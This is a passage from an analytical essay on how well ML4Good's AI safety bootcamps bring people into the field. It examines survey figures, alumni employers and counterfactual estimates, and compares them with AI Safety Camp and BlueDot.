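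That is less than half of 16. Some of the reduction must be for part-time work and some for people who would have got involved anyway, but the organisers didn't publish the calculation, so the split is unknown. However, across all of EffiSciences' AI safety activities, they counted 43 highly engaged people and 23 full-time equivalents, and described the 23 as the time those 43 people spent working. Taken literally, that description includes no deduction for what those people would have done anyway.

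CeSIA gave less precise figures when it asked for money on Manifund in 2024. It reported that the French team had reached more than 1,000 students and steered more than 30 people towards AI safety careers. The 2023 review had given 700 students and 30 careers. CeSIA probably reused the old careers figure, since it referred readers to the 2023 review for details, though the extra 300 students may have produced few new careers. Both counts include university courses and talks as well as camps.

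The organisers thought that motivating students mattered at least as much as teaching them, and wanted participants to see that they could be doing meaningful work within two years. Some participants described much the same effect. One who attended the German camp in 2024 wrote in *Reflections on ML4Good* that nobody becomes even remotely competent in technical AI safety in ten days, but that a camp might "ignite an internal spark". This participant most valued the chance to think about their own goals, closely followed by the friendships.

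*My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, by a participant in the UK camp of March 2024, describes how this can work. The people the author normally met socially and at work didn't know about the most serious risks from AI. After the author spent ten days among people who all thought AI safety was important, working on it no longer seemed weird. But internships were so scarce in 2023 that some of the 16 may have been eager to work in the field without finding a way into it.

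### What the surveys measured

ML4Good asks participants to rate their understanding before and after a camp. Claybrough reported on his page for the biosecurity bootcamp that the average rose from 2.76 to 3.47. He didn't give the scale, the wording of the question, the number of respondents or the camps they had attended. The gain of 0.71 would be 18% of the range on a scale from 1 to 5, or 8% on a scale from 1 to 10.

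Self-ratings can also understate or overstate how much participants learned. Beginners often don't know how much there is to learn and rate themselves too highly at the start, which would make their gain look smaller than it was. But people who have just spent ten days with teachers they like may overstate what they learned. A short test before and after the camp would avoid both problems.

Claybrough also reported an average score of 9 out of 10 for recommending the camp. In late 2024, CeSIA wrote that participants consistently rated it above 9. Ségerie's CV (2026) lists a 98% recommendation rate. This may be the share of participants who would recommend the camp rather than an average score, and that share would depend on which scores count as a yes. None of the three sources gives the number of respondents.

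Still, most participants probably liked the camps, since nearly all of those who wrote about them recommended them. But the participant from March 2024, who recommended the camp "emphatically", reported that many and perhaps most of the group had struggled emotionally, often feeling that they didn't belong there. A recommendation score doesn't measure these struggles, and it is weak evidence about participants' careers.

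ML4Good has collected far more information than it has published. Participants at the March 2024 camp filled in a feedback form every day, and *Reflections on ML4Good* describes the forms in Germany as "endless". The surveys after each camp should have added more, although Oliveira told Gaspar that participants don't sign a commitment to complete them. By August 2025, ML4Good had run 15 camps and had more than 300 alumni, and it listed evaluating its impact among its next director's tasks.

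### Where some alumni work

ML4Good's recruitment notices name alumni's employers but don't say how many work at each. *Governance Curriculum Developer & Lead Instructor*, a job advertisement from early 2025, lists the European AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, along with CeSIA, SaferAI and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language group working on global catastrophic risks. It also mentions internships at Redwood Research.

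In its notice for the spring 2026 camps, ML4Good said past participants had gone on to the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The summer notice replaced the Berkeley group with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Ségerie's CV adds the French AI company Mistral and LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

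These employers are relevant, and several are hard to get into. But one participant is enough to put an employer on the list, and CeSIA's inclusion is less surprising because ML4Good's founder runs it.

Ségerie also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. He doesn't explain how he got this number, which is high for programmes of this size. He counts more than 20 repeats of the original camp, which at 20 people each would make about 400 participants. "Hundreds" means at least 200, which would be half of them. Some of the 200 may have come through CeSIA's university courses instead, but the claim still requires a very high success rate or a broad definition of an AI safety career.

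CeSIA reported that the July 2024 camp in Brazil led participants to start or revive four AI safety groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil. The participant from March 2024 planned to review the options in technical governance, start a reading group, and apply for a teaching job at BlueDot Impact that one of the camp's teachers had mentioned. A participant in a 2025 French camp, who had applied after reading that participant's account, commented that they had left with the step-by-step plan they had lacked before.

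These examples don't show what participants typically do after a camp, because ML4Good picks the employers it advertises. People who write about a camp within weeks of attending are also probably keener than other participants.

### How many would have got there anyway?

The counterfactual effect of the first two camps is the number of people who became involved minus the number who would have done so without them. Suppose that half of the 16 would have become involved anyway. The camps then account for eight:

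$$16\times(1-0.5)=8$$

If a quarter would have done so, the result is 12, and if four-fifths would have, it is about three. The calculation assumes that the camps didn't deter anyone who would otherwise have joined the field. Eight is close to the organisers' 7.4, but the two figures measure different things, since the eight are people, some of whom may work on AI safety only part-time.

Because of how ML4Good selects participants, the share who would have entered AI safety anyway is hard to estimate but probably high. Staff look for motivation and plans, which also predict well who will enter the field without help. In its summer 2026 notice, ML4Good also looked for people who had already taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course or attending a university group.

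Many participants had been learning about AI safety before the camp too. *ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report* was written by a software engineer who had followed AI safety as a hobby for about two years and taken BlueDot's course. The participant from March 2024 had decided in late 2021 that technical AI safety was a good fit and had taken an introductory course in early 2022. They lost motivation, then regained it in 2023, probably because of the rapid developments around ChatGPT, and were already studying in their spare time when they applied. They called the camp the "step-change" they needed. It may well have been, but the course and ChatGPT had also played a part.

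When someone passes through several programmes, each can count that person's career as a success. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by a project manager who first came across AI governance as a career in a book by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and found the camp on its job board. Carreras con Impacto, a Latin American careers programme, presents its alumnus Fernando as one of its successes. He won a place at ML4Good and co-founded AI Safety Initiative Colombia. CeSIA credits the Brazilian camp with creating or reviving a Colombian group, quite possibly the same one.

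Christopher Clay found that many people attend more than one programme further along the career path. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he examined the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS but not ML4Good. Of these alumni, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and the true share may be higher because people are less likely to list minor programmes on LinkedIn. Clay estimated, quickly and by eye, that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety. He did not determine how many would have entered the field without their fellowship, but reported that several people who run fellowships badly want to know.

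Survey results can also mislead because people who reply may differ from people who don't. When Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp, it received replies from 24 of 249 past participants. Four of the 24, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start work on AI alignment. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the share among all 249 is 1.6%.

ML4Good's founders, Dana and colleagues, had a reasonable answer to some of this. They argued that most of the best students in France and other European countries hadn't yet learned about the most serious AI risks, so few would have found the field by themselves. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is for camps that seek applicants who have already taken a course.

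A second answer, that the camps start careers sooner, fits the later camps better. In a 2024 call for organisers and teachers, ML4Good argued that short, intense camps are particularly efficient at jumpstarting careers and give participants confidence in their ability to contribute. Someone who starts work two years early does two years of extra work, even if they would eventually have started without the camp. The 2023 estimate covers only the coming months, so it should capture some of this effect but can't show how much of it lasts.

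Other programmes have tried to measure the effect more directly. Arb Research looked up 101 participants from three online editions of AI Safety Camp and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before, not counting work from the camp itself. After it removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, eight people remained (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction. Both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, but its method was stricter than asking participants about the camp's effect.

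According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, later worked roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. BlueDot compared graduates' 2022 career plans with their 2024 survey answers and concluded that only 20 of the 105 newcomers wouldn't have been in the field without the course. It claimed to have helped the other 85 find good opportunities and do better work.

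| Programme | How it reached the estimate | Share of participants it added to the field |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, first two camps | Organisers' judgement | 21%, in full-time equivalents |
| AI Safety Camp, three editions | Publications before and after | 7.9% |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Stated plans and a later survey | About 6% |

ML4Good's rate could really be higher. A residential camp for about 20 carefully chosen people is more intensive than an online course, and counting publications misses the policy jobs that often appear in ML4Good's lists. But its estimate also has the least evidence behind it. If BlueDot's ratio of 20 in 105 applied to the 16 people from the first camps, the camps would account for three of them.

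ML4Good already asks applicants about their plans, so it could make the same comparison as BlueDot. It could also follow the 20 or so people it rejects after an interview. They would be slightly weaker than the people it accepts, since staff preferred the others, but ML4Good could correct for that by selecting at random among the applicants it finds hardest to choose between.
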